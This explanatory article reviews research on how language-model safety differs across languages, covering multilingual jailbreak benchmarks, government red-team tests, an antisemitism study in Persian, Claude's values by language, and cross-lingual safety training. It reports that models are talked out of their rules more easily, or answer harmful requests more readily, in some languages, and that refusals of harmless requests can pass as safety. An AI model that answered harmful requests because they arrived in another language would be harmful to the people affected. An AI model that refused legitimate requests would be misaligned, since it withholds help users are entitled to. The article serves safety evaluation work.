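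Auditors have since found a less regular pattern, with some models safest in English and others least safe in it. Results also vary by topic, even between languages with plenty of text. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) covers 39 models in five European languages and reports that Llama 3.2 was often unsafe on questions about tax crime in Italian but not in the other four.

### Separating unsafe models from hard requests

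Auditors usually measure safety as the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. A high share in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe in every language, that it handles Swahili badly, or that translation changed the requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to separate these causes. Exam designers use this method to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this study, language models take the place of students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

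The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that control how random the output is, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each request ten times in each language to every configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% and 97% of them.

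For model $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe response is

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The model's general safety |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) the model is in this language than in English |
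| $\beta_i$ | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | The difficulty of the language, for all requests and models |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero. In an example with invented numbers, a model with $\theta=2$ responds safely in English to a request with $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$ with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. If $\delta$ is −0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.3 in Swahili, the probability falls to $\sigma(0.9)$, or 71%. If this request also has a $\tau$ of 1 in Swahili, the probability falls to 48%.

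Different combinations of these terms can fit the data equally well. For example, adding 0.1 to a language's $\gamma$ and subtracting 0.1 from the $\tau$ of every request changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests whose results varied little across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. For the other requests, the method keeps $\tau$ small unless the data clearly support a larger value. But the 40 requests can't separate $\gamma$ from $\delta$. If every model is slightly less safe in Swahili, the formula can fit the same results by treating Swahili as slightly harder, so $\gamma$ doesn't measure the language alone.

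The researchers tested the formula by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them. It ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without $\tau$. When they hid a whole language, the figure was 87.5%. When they hid a whole model family, however, the formula did slightly worse than a simple table of average results for each request and language (83% against 86%).

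### When English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was less safe in English than in any other language tested, including the low-resource ones. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16.

| Family | Unsafe responses, all languages (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8 | 0 of 24 |
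| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1 | 16 of 16 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. Grok models gave unsafe responses more often in English (22.0% of requests) than in Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). The difference was largest when they did not reason before answering, with unsafe responses to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek and Claude had such low rates overall that the differences between languages are probably small in absolute terms.

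A model can look safe in Bengali because it fails to understand the request. The original Llama assistant often failed to understand requests in Basque. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for such failures in English and three low-resource languages. They found them in only 2.2% of responses, and excluding those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of requests, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. The matching totals are partly a coincidence, because eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. The evidence that English is not always the safest language is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which companies' models are least safe in English. The second test also used only one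 response per request, and in the researchers' simulations, single responses were so noisy that most of the underlying pattern disappeared.

They have no firm explanation for the reversal. Requests written in English may work best in English, or companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

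### How much mistranslation explains

Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of requests that were harder than the language's general difficulty would suggest. In the other seven languages, the share was 17–27%. The requests with the largest values of $\tau$ tended to involve physical crimes such as theft, rather than abstract topics such as discrimination.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$ across all requests (a correlation of about −0.10). Native speakers who rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations found notable problems in 11% of them, although human translators had done the work.

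Bad translations matter more in the extreme cases. Six of the 50 request-language pairs with the most extreme $\tau$ were severe mistranslations, three times as many as expected by chance. In one, a question about stealing a car became, in Bengali, a question about warming one up. The judge's scale runs from refusing to enabling harm and has no score for a sensible answer to a harmless question, which may be why this mistranslation made models look unsafe. The same request accounts for seven of the 15 largest $\tau$ values, in seven languages. The English original uses a slang term, so its wording may be a bigger cause than any one translator's mistakes.

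Most of the extreme cases were not bad translations, however. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated cases and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. Some requests in the set also do not deserve a refusal. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless in English, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's own credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe, so a low unsafe rate can partly reflect excessive caution.

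### Testing by national institutes

Government bodies have tested fewer models but had people read many more of the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described the test in *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (February 2025), so both models are now old.

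Human annotators found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were usually a little lower than in English, but within about 10–15 points. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to talk them out of their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring 8 and 14 points lower than in the best language.

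The automated judge was much less reliable here than in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The most common cause was that the judge accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In Farsi, it also missed refusals unless they came at the very beginning of the response.

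Some responses were hard to assess. For example, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Most languages had few annotators, and the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little. Vij and colleagues treat the findings as indicative and the lessons about method as the main result.

Speakers of a language may have little control over a test that covers it. Kenya annotated the Swahili responses and wrote the Swahili analysis, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures. Singapore, which led the joint test, has also run a competition to find weaknesses in AI systems. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), participants got past safeguards more often in the region's languages than in English.

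### Antisemitism in Persian and English

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation* in July 2026. ADL researchers asked four widely used models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1) eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, repeating each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. That makes 640 responses, although ADL gives the total as 800.

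All four models identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. One question used a derogatory Persian adjective that means roughly "Jew-like". Gemini called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and military strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The ADL suggests that models repeat the adjective without comment because it is so common in Persian text, and that fewer Persian texts explain why it is offensive.

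The Persian answers were also shorter and less up to date. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. When asked about American deaths in the war, Gemini named the conflict in English but answered in Persian as if the war had not started. The war was only a few weeks old, so the models could hardly have learned about it in pretraining. The English answers probably relied on a web search, and the missing links suggest the assistants searched less often for Persian questions. If so, developers could fix this part of the problem without new Persian training data.

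The headline of ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is stronger than the examples support. Some of Grok's Persian answers warned that a phrase was offensive or had antisemitic undertones, though they hedged more than the English ones. ADL's researchers did not score the answers numerically. They read the Persian ones in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of only 20. The findings about missing links and outdated facts are therefore firmer than those about tone.

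### Warmer in Arabic

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Claude is warmer in Arabic than in other languages. Their source was Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 languages that people use most on the company's website. According to Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026), the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

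Anthropic's researchers selected conversations about subjective matters, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. They had Claude record which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each of its answers expressed. They then reduced the values to four scales based on which ones tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

| Scale | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
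|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" means giving a polished, confident answer instead of dwelling on uncertainty. The languages differed most on the first scale. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and praised people's ideas more, while in English and Russian it challenged assumptions and corrected details more often. The researchers note that someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may end up with a better opinion of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

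The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values between conversations, so language is far from determining how Claude behaves. The labels may also be biased, because Claude assigned them and might label ordinary Arabic courtesy as unusual warmth. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Training for consistent values may be less effective in languages with less training data, and the kinds of text in that data also vary between languages.

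A journalist found much smaller differences in opinions. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model 15 questions, three times each, in English and five other languages. Many were based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. In every language, the models rejected favouring a son's education over a daughter's. One exception to this similarity across languages was a question about attending a protest, which DeepSeek encouraged in English but discouraged in Chinese.

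These results are compatible, because a model can give the same opinion in Arabic but express it more gently. Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English before answering when she used the chat window, which might keep its opinions similar across languages. But she asked most of her questions another way and saw no reasoning there, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Local norms and defects

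Some differences in how models refuse across languages probably reflect politeness. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and suggest that a blunt "no" would seem impolite. A Farsi answer that explains the problem before declining protects people just as well as an English one that starts with "I cannot".

Politeness becomes a defect when it changes the substance of an answer. When asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea in English but disagreed only faintly in Farsi, writing that girls could benefit from education. The annotators had to accept the Farsi answer under their guidelines, but they warned that it could reinforce the user's belief. In another case, the English answer advised reporting a neighbour who was making illegal firearms, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour directly.

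One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone who reads both languages would learn different facts or act differently after reading the two answers. By that standard, warmth in Arabic is harmless if Claude still points out that the business plan will lose money. The outdated Persian answers that ADL found are a defect under any cultural norm. The adjective in ADL's test is harder to classify because ADL applied what it calls a Western framework, although Persian speakers reviewed its questions and findings. But Persian speakers also understand the word as an insult, and its common use is a poor reason for a model to ignore that.

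Sometimes the right answer depends on where the user is, and language is an unreliable guide to location. The Cantonese annotator assessed answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired there, so a request meant to test whether models help with copyright violations was legal. French is an official language in 27 countries, and a model that assumes the user is in France will often apply the wrong law.

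Moral questions have no such simple test. Piper argues that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, whatever the local majority thinks, and that a model should not become sexist to suit sexist users. Anthropic leaves open how much Claude's values should vary across languages, and says that deciding this would require understanding what speakers of each language want. Upholding equal rights can conflict with following users' preferences, but a developer could reasonably let those preferences shape a model's tone more than its position on people's rights.

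### How models represent refusal

A model that refuses harmful requests less reliably in Swahili may never have learned to refuse in that language, or it may not recognize the requests as harmful. Research on model internals favours the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors largely governs whether it refuses. They also cite a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, who describe this direction in their title as "universal" across languages that have had safety training. If the languages share this direction, refusals probably weaken at the earlier step, where the model connects the words of a request with the idea of harm.

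Peng and Søgaard found earlier that models' representations of physical concepts match less well across languages than those of abstract ones. A model might therefore connect a Javanese word for discrimination with its English counterpart more reliably than it connects a word for a weapon. This would fit the large values of $\tau$ for physical crimes.

In behavioural tests, Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others too, and that a single factor dominated the results. They take this as a sign of one shared mechanism. But a company that trains its models carefully to refuse weapons requests probably does the same for fraud, which would produce the same pattern even if each type had its own mechanism. The single factor was also much less dominant on XSafety. Other researchers have found weaker secondary directions involved in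 safety, so one direction is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

### Carrying the English margin over

If a model already separates safe answers from unsafe ones well in English, a developer can make that separation the target for its other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from pairs of answers to a harmful request, one safe ($y_w$) and one unsafe ($y_l$). For each pair they calculate a margin:

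$$\mathrm{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the formula compares the average log-probability per token. The table shows the average margin of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests and how often its own responses to them were unsafe.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
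| Margin | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unsafe responses (%) | 9 | 15 | 22 | 50 | 57 | 55 |

A margin of 1.58 means a typical token in the safe answer is almost five times as probable as one in the unsafe answer. In Swahili, the two are almost equally probable.

MPO trains the model to lower

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_{\text{other}}-\mathrm{RG}_{\text{English}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_{\text{English}}-h_{\text{English}}^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big].$$

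The first term pulls the margin in the other language towards the English margin for the same request, as computed by a frozen copy of the original model. The number $\beta$ scales the margin in the other language. The second term keeps the model's internal vectors for English text, $h$, close to their original values. DPO instead learns from the translated pairs how strongly to prefer an answer, so translation noise affects it more.

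Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, with averages over English and five other languages.

| | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

MPO also did better than the other methods when the training data came from weaker translation systems. Scores on general knowledge and conversation hardly changed, and mathematics outside English improved. The English margins were essential, as using Bengali margins as the target instead raised the average to 58.2%.

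The fall in English from 14.6% to 2.2% is odd for a method that should leave English largely unchanged. Part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more in every language, and none of the general tests measures wrongful refusals. Tokenization may also distort the target. If a Bengali text takes three times as many tokens as the English one and has the same total log-probability, the margin per token is a third as large. Equal margins per token would then require a stronger preference for safe answers in Bengali than in English.

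Zhao and colleagues justify copying from English by calling safety guidelines universal. That is easier to accept for theft than for copyright, because copyright law varies by country. The method also needs a language in which the model is already safe, and English may not be the best choice. For Qwen 2.5, Chinese margins worked better as the target. In a model like Grok, which gave more unsafe responses in English than in Bengali, copying the English margins could make responses in other languages less safe.
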